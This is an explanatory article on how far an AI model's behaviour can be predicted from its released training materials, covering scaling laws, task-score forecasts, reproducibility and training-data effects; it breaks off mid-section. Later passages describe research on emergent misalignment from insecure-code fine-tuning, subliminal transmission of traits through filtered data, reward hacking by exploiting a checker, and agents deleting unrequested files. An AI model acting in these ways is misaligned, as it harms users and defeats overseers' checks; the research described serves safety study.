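# Predicting an AI model's behaviour before release: what training materials reveal and what testing adds

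## What is released with a model, and what predicting its behaviour means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, in which surrounding software lets the model take actions such as searching the web, editing files and running commands.

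Developers train these models with a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further until it answers questions and follows instructions. Some developers release nearly every file they used. Others provide a price list, access to the model through their servers and a document of test results. Release materials are whatever a developer makes available about a model, such as training data, code, settings, the learned numbers or documentation. How well can someone predict a model's behaviour in use by studying these materials, and how much can testing before release add where that study is not enough?

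### The making of a model, stage by stage

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text and runs a training program over it. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's numbers, called weights or parameters, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this step many times. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation of Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss institutions ETH Zürich, EPFL and CSCS, learned from 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages.

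After this stage, the developer could publish the training text, the scripts that cleaned it, the training code, the hyperparameters, the random seed and the weights. Hyperparameters are settings the developer picks before training starts, such as the model's size, how much text it processes at once (the batch size) and how large each update to the weights is (the learning rate). The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of the run, including the starting values of the weights. There are usually also copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints.

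A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with four more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Apertus 1.5, which came out in October 2026, the developers started from the old weights and did more pretraining, this time including images and audio, on about 4 trillion further tokens for the small model (8 billion parameters) and 2 trillion for the large one (70 billion). Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthened whatever had led to right answers. After that, the developers used pairs of better and worse answers to shift probability towards the better ones. Only the small model went through a final stage, which trained it towards the Apertus charter, a published statement of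 the principles that should guide the models. Each stage has its own data and produces its own checkpoint, and any stage can change the model in areas its data didn't cover.

Even the finished model does not output text. It outputs a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and a separate step, sampling, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual rule is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

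where T is the temperature. Near zero, the top-scoring token wins almost every time; at higher values the unlikely tokens get their chance. So the same weights can answer the same question differently on Monday and on Tuesday. The materials from this stage are small and easy to overlook: the sampling settings, the template that lays out a conversation for the model, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the operator puts ahead of the user's words.

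### From fully open to closed

Apertus 1.5 is about as open as a model gets. Xu and colleagues count five kinds of openness (weights, data, code, recipes and values) and say that a reader can retrace every stage from the published files. Those files include the weights after each post-training stage, the training and evaluation code, a list of every dataset with its version and licence, the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs. Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model trained entirely on AMD chips, was released in much the same way. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from every major stage, configurations, data mixtures, code and evaluation protocols.

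By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a closed model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, lists the information customers get, which includes a name for calling the model over the internet, prices, a context window of a million tokens, a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and benchmark scores that Anthropic measured itself. Anthropic does not release the weights, training data, code or hyperparameters. Its customers should also leave out sampling settings such as temperature, so outsiders lose the usual way of making answers repeatable. Frontier laboratories do publish system cards that report a model's tests and their results, so reading the release materials of a closed model largely means reading about the laboratory's own testing.

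Even when an outside evaluator gets special access, the public may not see everything it finds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, and quotes METR as saying that the public version also lacks some of the findings that most informed METR's view of the risk.

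Open-weight models fall between the two ends. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run the models on their own machines, but keep the data and the training process private, so outsiders cannot check what went into them. Most models that people call open source are of this kind, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. One of its examples is Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

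Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, and that the most capable models are behind proprietary interfaces. People most want to predict the behaviour of these highly capable models, but fully open models have the most training material available to read. Evidence on how well such material predicts behaviour therefore has to come mainly from models well short of the frontier.

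### Where the behaviour sits

A language model's code doesn't contain rules for the model's behaviour that a reader could look up, as the code of ordinary software does. In a tax program, for example, a programmer wrote the rule for each deduction, and a reader can find it. A language model's code instead describes how the layers of the network connect, how to score the model's guesses during training, and how to adjust the weights after a bad one. Whether the model will flatter a user or refuse to answer a medical question depends on the weights that training produces, which are billions of unlabelled numbers.

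The raw pretrained Apertus model and the finished assistant, for example, have the same architecture, so the same code can run both, but the pretrained model rambles on from a question while the assistant answers it. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at the closed laboratory OpenAI, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI only looks as if engineers had built each ability on purpose. He says they mostly harness what comes out of one simple and less interpretable process, the training of a predictor on a very large body of data.

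Behaviour therefore needs a definition that does not refer to code. A workable one is the distribution of a model's outputs and actions given an input and a setting, written p(y | x, s), where x is the input, y is the output, and s is everything else in play, such as the system prompt, the available tools and the earlier turns of the conversation. A description of a model's behaviour is incomplete without the setting, which can have a large effect. Apertus 1.5 has a thinking mode controlled by a flag in the conversation template, and switching it on raises the small model's mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points with no change to the weights. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass a check. According to TecAdmin, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

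Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, offer a way to say how good a prediction is. They treat the model as a function from an input and a source of randomness to an output. A simpler function takes the same input and predicts one feature of the output, for example whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. (They call this simpler function a "behaviour"; it is closer to what most people would call a prediction about behaviour.) Its value is the mutual information,

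I = H(output) − H(output | prediction)

that is, how much of the uncertainty about the output disappears once the prediction is in hand. They compute this over a chosen distribution of inputs, and that choice matters: a rule that works on ordinary questions may tell nothing about strings of gibberish.

### Four things one might predict

People who disagree about whether AI is predictable often have different predictions in mind. It helps to separate four, in rising order of difficulty.

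The easiest is the average loss, the model's mean prediction error on text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

This quantity is also called log-perplexity. Laboratories tend not to publish it, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely held trade secrets. In November 2026, however, OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from roughly 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the later model. That rise seems small beside the change in what the models could do, which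 is part of the difficulty of predicting behaviour from this figure.

Someone who knows a model's size, data and computing power can predict its loss using fitted formulas called scaling laws. The date alone is not enough to predict it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An outsider who had extrapolated from the earlier trend would not have predicted this acceleration.

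The next thing to predict is the score on a named task. In November 2026, Ai2, an American research institute, published a suite of five small, fully open models. In *Introducing Olmicro*, a trend line through the scores of the four smaller models came within 0.3 points of the largest model's average of 56.5 on a set of benchmarks. This result covers only one model, and averaging over many tasks hides the variation in each. Loss alone would not have given the score. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces Pachocki's own caveats that loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without changing its loss.

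A benchmark score mostly measures capability, which is what a model can do when pushed to perform. Safety also depends on propensity, which is what the model tends to do without that push. Predicting propensity here means estimating the rate of a known misbehaviour, such as a coding agent deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. This requires a definition that separates bad outputs from acceptable ones, a description of the inputs and settings the agent will meet, and the probability of a bad output in each. Rare misbehaviour is easy to miss in testing. If the agent deletes such files once in 10,000 sessions, a few hundred trial runs will probably show nothing, but it will happen about a hundred times a day in a service with a million daily sessions.

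Misbehaviour that nobody has listed is the hardest kind to predict, because without a definition there is nothing to count. OpenAI has the same problem with capabilities. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects new ones to appear as log-perplexity enters the range of 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and allows that the company may not be testing for them. If a developer with access to every file cannot name the next capability, a reader of the published files is unlikely to predict how it will be misused.

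### Reading and re-running

A fully open release includes the data, code and hyperparameters, so someone could train the model again and watch what it does. That would be building and testing the model, rather than predicting its behaviour from the materials.

Holtzman and colleagues point out that if a model always gives the same output to the same input, the most informative "prediction" of its output is a run of the model itself. They call this case degenerate because it leaves no uncertainty but brings nobody closer to an explanation. Running published weights is a test in the same sense, though a much less expensive one. Ai2's trend line falls between prediction and testing, since it required training runs, but not of the model whose score it predicted.

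Retraining a model is also very expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives recipes and results for 48 models of one type, but the researchers had no clearance to release the weights, so anyone who wants to reproduce those models must retrain them. That is feasible for research models. For the largest models, Holtzman and colleagues propose a thought experiment about the "Newformer", a new kind of model that outperforms all others and has public training data, but is too expensive for anyone, including its makers, to train again. Smaller versions do not show the interesting behaviour, so researchers have to observe the Newformer itself to find out what it does, even though they can read all its training data.

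A second training run also may not reproduce the first. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) cites work on reinforcement learning programs playing Atari games, in which changing only the random seed led to markedly different results. Those programs are very different from language models, so the effect may not be the same size. Still, someone who retrains a model from its materials gets a related model rather than an exact copy, and would have to measure how similar the two are.

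### The claim from 2022

The same paper by Ganguli and colleagues, who were mostly at Anthropic, contains the best-known statement on this question. They hold that large models combine two seemingly incompatible properties. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, but nobody can tell in advance which specific capabilities a model will have or what it will output. They compare this to weather, where a season's average is much easier to forecast than a given day because single points vary far more than broad averages. Any one task is a tiny part of everything the model might output, so performance on it can change fast while overall performance changes slowly.

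The best example is arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The GPT-3 family had no model between those last two sizes, a thirteenfold gap, so the improvement may have been less abrupt than it looks. Gopher, a model from DeepMind, did little better than chance on a broad knowledge test at all sizes below 6 billion parameters, and scored 60 per cent at 280 billion. The third example, from Google, has no such gap between model sizes. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

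People can type anything into a language model, and some of what it can do stays unknown until someone enters the right input. Ganguli and colleagues mention *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game whose developers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play. Players found that with suitable inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them indirect access to the full model. A model's outputs are as open-ended as its inputs, even when the model, topic and task are fixed.

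These two halves are independent. One is the empirical claim that scores on specific tasks jump without warning. The evidence for it in 2022 was three sets of curves from models that are now very old, and better measurements and formulas could overturn it. The other half would still hold, because even a very good formula for loss or test scores would not have let the makers of *AI Dungeon* predict what their players would type.

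## What compute, hyperparameters and training code predict

Ganguli and colleagues could call loss predictable because a scaling law relates it to model size and the amount of training text. Predicting task scores requires a second formula, which builds on the first and fails for many tasks. Neither formula includes a term for how a model tends to behave.

### A formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They recorded the final loss of each and searched for constants that would make one formula match them all:

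L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from limited size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The third is the added loss from limited training, since the developer trains for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

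The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about 21 per cent and doubling the text cuts the training penalty by about 18 per cent, but increasing either does not reduce E.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022 most large models had learned from about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. One of them was Gopher, the DeepMind model mentioned earlier. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Gopher's budget would go further on a model a quarter of the size with over four times the text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, to check. The formula gives these losses for the two:

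| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty (A / N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Training penalty (B / D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by about 0.03, and its extra training text lowers it by about 0.09. When the two models were tested, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of documents. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of those documents may also have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, and that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

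### How firm the constants are

The published constants were wrong, though the error barely affects the example. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. They refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They traced the difference to two mistakes. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the training penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early, because the original team averaged the errors over their data points instead of summing them.

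With the new constants (unrounded), Chinchilla's predicted loss rises from 1.94 to 1.97. But the part of that loss that more parameters and more text could remove falls from about 0.25 to about 0.16. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the old constants imply that the best use of a Chinchilla-sized compute budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

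Careful fitting does not remove the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and fitted the formula in the standard way, which starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one and keeps the best. They then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 when extended to 300 times the largest training budget in the data. Some of that difference comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, two fits within 1 per cent of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of about 75.

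The factors are this large partly because the curve is nearly flat at high compute, so a small change in loss corresponds to a very large change in budget. Forecasting the loss is therefore much safer than forecasting the budget. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that discards whole regions of constants once it proves that they cannot fit well. It returns the range of losses that the remaining constants allow, instead of a single curve.

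Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size for a given compute budget by comparing models of different sizes at that budget and fitting a parabola to the results. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) attributes errors in this method's extrapolations to poor experimental design, and finds signs of the same flaws in prominent scaling studies.

### Where the hyperparameters come in

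The formula leaves out the learning rate, the batch size and most of what a training script contains. It assumes that these were chosen well, and a bad choice can distort the law itself. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used such a law to advise developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow in the same proportion. They attribute part of the difference to one hyperparameter, the schedule by which the learning rate falls during training. Kaplan's team used a schedule of the same length for every model, so results measured partway through training were worse than those of a model whose schedule ended at that point. This made training on less text look less effective than it was.

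How much tuning does a scaling law need? Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested this directly. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted the law to the best ones at each size, and checked it on models of up to 268 million. What they varied was the number of hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size:

| Configurations per size | Result |
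|---|---|
| 4 | no visible law |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | a clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | an accurate law |

Other decisions mattered less. Each of six reasonable ways to count a model's parameters gave a usable scaling law. Letting the learning rate fall during training cut the squared error on the largest model by 98 per cent, but the models followed a rough scaling law even without it.

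Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The exact settings in a large model's configuration file therefore probably matter less to the loss. But the formula describes well-tuned models, and the file usually lists only the settings of the final run. Without a record of the search, a reader has to assume that the model was well tuned.

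Lourie and colleagues advise against long extrapolations, even with thorough tuning. They fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mostly because the estimates of the floor E varied widely. They recommend small experiments for qualitative questions, such as which of two designs trains more easily. They used such experiments to settle where in the network to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range, a question that had taken the field nearly three years. This took about as much compute as a handful of training runs with a billion parameters.

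### From loss to task scores

Even an accurate loss forecast leaves much of a model's behaviour unpredicted, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The formula puts their losses 0.06 apart. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and Chinchilla 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Chinchilla's score was already higher than the 63.4 per cent that a group of competitive forecasters had expected from the best model of June 2023. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, Gopher scored 29.5 per cent and Chinchilla 43.6 per cent. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of 25,000 unprompted samples from each model. The average was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a difference that Hoffmann and colleagues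 call negligible. They conclude that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of loss.

A second formula is supposed to fill this gap. In its usual form, the score y on a task depends on the loss x as

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models on that task. If the formula holds, a developer can forecast the large model's loss from the scaling law and then read off its score.

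*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 ordinary benchmark tasks and found that scores followed such a curve on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On each of the other 28, as loss improved, scores got worse, rose and then fell, scattered too widely to be useful, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

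The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. The models in that study were trained on different collections of web text, so comparing them required a common validation set. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, C4, when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was computer code, the order reversed. A reader of a published scaling curve could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which training data was better, depending on which validation text was used, and there is no obvious right choice.

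The trends also did not always hold from one laboratory to another. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one group's experiments and a clean one in another's, although their training text overlapped. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Some irregularities had simple causes, as when a reading test showed no trend in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The figure of 39 per cent therefore describes one set of experiments and may not hold for others. It is still a good reason not to trust a forecast for a task until someone has checked that task.

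### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The longest argument has been about tasks on which scores stay flat in smaller models and then jump in larger ones. The usual example is GPT-3's arithmetic scores, described earlier. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers.

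Suppose, for example, that a task requires five digits in a row, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, so the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. This looks like a jump to a researcher who gives credit only for complete answers, but one who gives credit for each digit would see a straight line and could have extended it to larger models.

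The 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues cites later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" even with better metrics. Its 2026 successor says that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

The smooth metric isn't always the one that matters. A customer adding up an invoice needs the whole sum to be right. To forecast that from per-digit accuracy, a developer must know how errors on different digits are correlated, and the formula above assumes they are independent. The jump can therefore surprise users even if it is an effect of the metric.

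### Equal loss, equal capability

In a 2026 paper, Lourie (also the first author of the 39 per cent result) and colleagues are more optimistic about what loss can predict. Their central assumption, which comes from work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, is that two models with the same pretraining data and the same loss will have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters or architecture. Lourie and colleagues checked this on a few tasks, including easy school science questions, and found that the scores of two different architectures followed a single trend when plotted against loss.

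This fits the earlier finding, because the reversals between RedPajama and C4 came from changing the data, and the new claim holds only when the data stays fixed. But the new paper's evidence is thin, covering a few tasks and models of at most 134 million parameters.

The claim is also limited, however much evidence supports it. It implies that two models at the same loss will have similar scores, but not what those scores will be at a loss no model has reached. It can therefore help someone choose between two designs, because the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the associated abilities with less compute, but it can't help predict what the next, larger model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that researchers rely on loss when they want to improve a model, not when they want to predict its capabilities.

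### After post-training

The formulas so far describe pretrained models, and almost nobody uses those directly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what pretraining compute can tell about models that have also gone through post-training. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve to the level that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute stay below:

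q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + exp(−(a + b · z)))

Here z is the base-ten logarithm of the pretraining compute, y₀ is the curve's lowest level, H is its height, and a and b set where and how steeply it rises. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curve reaches 83 per cent on an instruction-following test and 54 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics test.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a curve lasts by fitting it to older models and checking it on those released in the following months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics, too many new models scored above it, because developers kept finding better ways to train for mathematics at the same compute. Knowing the compute improved the predictions moderately. Averaged over the benchmarks, the error in the share of models falling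 below the predicted limit was 2.2 percentage points with the S-shaped curve and 3.6 with a single fixed level for all models.

This is useful for a developer who wants to know what a compute budget might achieve, but it gives a ceiling for a population of models, not a forecast for any one of them. Pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions, so post-training determines much of the score in those two areas. Two assistants built on the same base model have the same pretraining compute and so the same ceiling, even if one was trained to refuse medical questions and the other to answer them.

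### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

A scaling law uses two or three numbers from a release. The rest of the material, such as the code, the full configuration and the training logs, might allow a better forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of this on 682 real training runs from public sources, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The forecasters were eleven language models and eight conventional methods. For each run, they received the configuration, a description of the experiment, excerpts from the training code and the first 20 per cent of the training curve, and had to predict the curve at eight later points.

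Zhao and colleagues compared every forecast with the lazy option of repeating the last value seen:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value)

with the ratio averaged geometrically over runs. A perfect forecast scores 1 and the lazy one scores 0. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 0.66, so its typical error was about a third of the lazy forecast's. But a small neural network built to extend curves, which received no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. On reward curves, which track how well a model does during reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 0.43, and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison managed 0.13. Scores fell again on sparsely logged runs from hobbyists and small groups, where Opus 5 reached only 0.31.

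Most of the skill on loss curves therefore came from the curve rather than the files. Giving Opus 5 the description and code as well raised its skill on reward curves from 0.33 to 0.43. On loss curves, the same information helped some models and hurt others. In a separate check on 200 runs, neither the description nor the code consistently improved predictions. Zhao and colleagues note that the text was rarely specific to the run. Adding the complete curves of three similar past runs helped much more, cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39 per cent.

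One small experiment shows that knowing about a code change can greatly improve predictions of a model's final loss. Researchers trained 72 versions of a model with 124 million parameters. In half of them, a code change froze part of the network after the first 20 per cent of training, too late to affect the part of the loss curve available for prediction. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 the configuration and a description of each run, and asked them to predict which run in a pair would end with the lower loss. Both were right on all 36 pairs that differed in this change, whereas picking the run with the lower loss at the end of the available curve was right 46 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would add 0.098 to the loss, and the measured increase was 0.116. This is strong evidence that a written description of a training change can be enough to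 predict its effect on loss, though the experiment tested only one kind of change in one small model.

Failures were much harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When a failure was 2 per cent of the training budget away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions made earlier were less accurate. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41 per cent of failures. A simple threshold caught more, but it used the same measurement that had defined 38 of the failures.

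*Tea Leaves* tests forecasts of training curves and does not measure model behaviour. Reward curves come closest, since they rise when a model does what the training program rewards. But a coding model may earn its reward by writing programs that work or by exploiting a flaw in the checker. The curve can look the same in both cases, so even someone who could forecast it perfectly would not know how the model earned its reward.

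### When everything in the release is fixed

Even with the same code, data and hyperparameters, retraining can produce a somewhat different model. One reason is the random seed, which often sets both the starting weights and the order of the training text. A complete release includes the seed, but even reusing it doesn't guarantee an exact copy. Processors split long sums into pieces and may add the pieces in a different order each time, which can change the last digits of the result because computers round. Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the one before, so differences between the weights of two runs can grow over many thousands of steps. Engineers can often force a fixed order, though this slows training somewhat and doesn't help a reader who has different chips.

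Many sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well, and the data doesn't determine which of them training will reach. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. It matters most where the training data does little to constrain the model's behaviour, which is also where unexpected behaviour is likely. For example, some side effects of fine-tuning disappear when a developer trains the model again.

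The evidence on ordinary text suggests the opposite. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For the most controlled part of the study, they trained 18 models themselves, using three quite different architectures with six seeds each. For each seed, all three architectures received the same text in the same order. They recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to particular words in tens of thousands of sentences from the web.

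The models went through the same phases. Their predictions first followed how common each word is, then how often it comes after the previous word, and then how often it comes after longer and longer sequences of words. The curves for different seeds were almost indistinguishable. From the eightieth training step onwards, the log-probabilities from any two of the 18 models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even when the architectures differed. Three simple quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions: a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the sentence.

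A second training run will probably predict everyday prose much as the first did, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to study a model by retraining it. This result is weaker evidence about the behaviours that safety evaluators look for. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14 per cent of the variance unshared. Michaelov and colleagues also deliberately chose unremarkable sentences, and removed any that a classifier gave more than a 10 per cent chance of being toxic. None of the models was an assistant or an agent, so the study did not cover refusals, flattery or the misuse of tools.

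One exception among the curves came from a group of GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds. A late checkpoint of one model was far enough from the others to widen the error bars for the whole group. Nobody could have identified it from the data and code, which were the same for every model. It was visible because several seeds were available for comparison, which is rare for large models. The Pythia family, a set of fully open research models, has nine extra seeds for each size up to 410 million parameters, but none for its larger models, which go up to 12 billion.

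## What people and models can foresee by reading the training data

Scaling laws account only for the amount of training data. Someone who reads the data can predict some behaviour directly from its content. It is much harder to spot examples that will change the model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover.

### What the data shows plainly

A model trained on a lot of Swedish and almost no Tamil will write Swedish much better than Tamil. A model will also know little about topics missing from its training text, and nothing about events after its developer stopped collecting it. If a passage appears hundreds of times, as a software licence might, the model may learn to recite it word for word. Post-training examples affect behaviour more directly. If most of the example answers open with a compliment, the assistant's answers probably will too.

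Predictions made by reading the training data can be very reliable. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model separately for each of six traits, such as a preference for cats or an interest in chemistry, using questions and answers that all expressed the trait. Each time, the model showed the trait in every test answer.

Training data also contains patterns that nobody intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers attribute such failures to how developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. For example, if the prompts in a coding collection happen to be unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal requests with code.

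Murray and colleagues traced several of Tülu 3's failures to its post-training data, all of which its developers had published. Their tool starts from a bad answer and looks for a feature of the prompt that the model could have learned to associate with that behaviour. The causes were often simple, such as an unnoticed correlation or a narrow set of examples used to represent a broad idea. But the method only works once a failure is known. Someone reading the same data before training would find a huge number of accidental correlations and have no obvious way to tell which ones the model would learn.

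### Insecure code, bird names and strings of numbers

The best-known surprise came when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on computer code with security flaws. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming and counted the answers that were coherent but harmful or malicious. The training had made the models misbehave far outside programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

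Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested a wider range of questions. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on the insecure code and gave them 2,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot site. GPT-5.4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the average was about 28. When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, the average was about 50.

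In a later experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained on outdated bird names began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. They called this weird generalization. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested for the same persona with 81 questions, such as what year it is and where most people buy their food. A small model scored zero before fine-tuning. An automated search for innocent-looking training data produced the persona only weakly, with an average score of at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

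Number sequences give a reader even less evidence of what a model will learn. Cloud and colleagues took a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those sequences acquired the trait, although the sequences contained no reference to it. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

Ye and colleagues measured a related effect with ordinary text. They told a teacher model to adopt one of eight behaviours and answer everyday prompts as briefly as possible. They deleted every answer in which a keyword filter or another language model found a hint of the behaviour. They drew 2,048 datasets from the remaining answers, and training on 1,634 of these (80 per cent) still made a student model show the behaviour more often than before.

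One explanation is that the teacher's trait makes many unrelated wordings slightly more likely. A reader wouldn't notice the trait in a single answer, but the small shifts all push the student in the same direction and add up over a dataset.

### Personas or ordinary learning

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model takes on a persona. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious person might write insecure code for an unsuspecting user, so training on such code could make the model more likely to act like that kind of person in general, including in conversations about cooking or politics. Some researchers have looked for a single "misalignment direction", a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that is shared by models trained on different harmful data.

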